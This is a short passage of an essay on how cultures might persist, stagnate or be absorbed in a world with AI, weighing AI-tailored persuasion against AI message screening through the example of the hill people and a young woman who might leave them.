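| Cultures pass themselves on well | Sealed enclaves | Many cultures that last and learn from one another |
| Cultures pass themselves on badly | General stagnation | One culture takes over |

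One culture could take over without anyone planning it, because its ideas spread faster than others. AI could help them spread by tailoring persuasion to each person. Communities might respond by using AI to screen every message from outside, which would protect their customs but might keep members from learning about other ways to live. The hill people would probably want some such protection, at least for their children, but every restriction would make it a little harder for the young woman to leave.

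Ramsahoye prefers many cultures in contact with one another, but does not want variety to last for its own sake. Ramsahoye would consider even a world of entirely good societies a lesser moral catastrophe if they stayed different forever and no process of reflection selected the most morally advanced. That brings back the idea that all societies are on one path, with some further along than others. Before agreeing to take part, the hill people could reasonably ask who would do the selecting.
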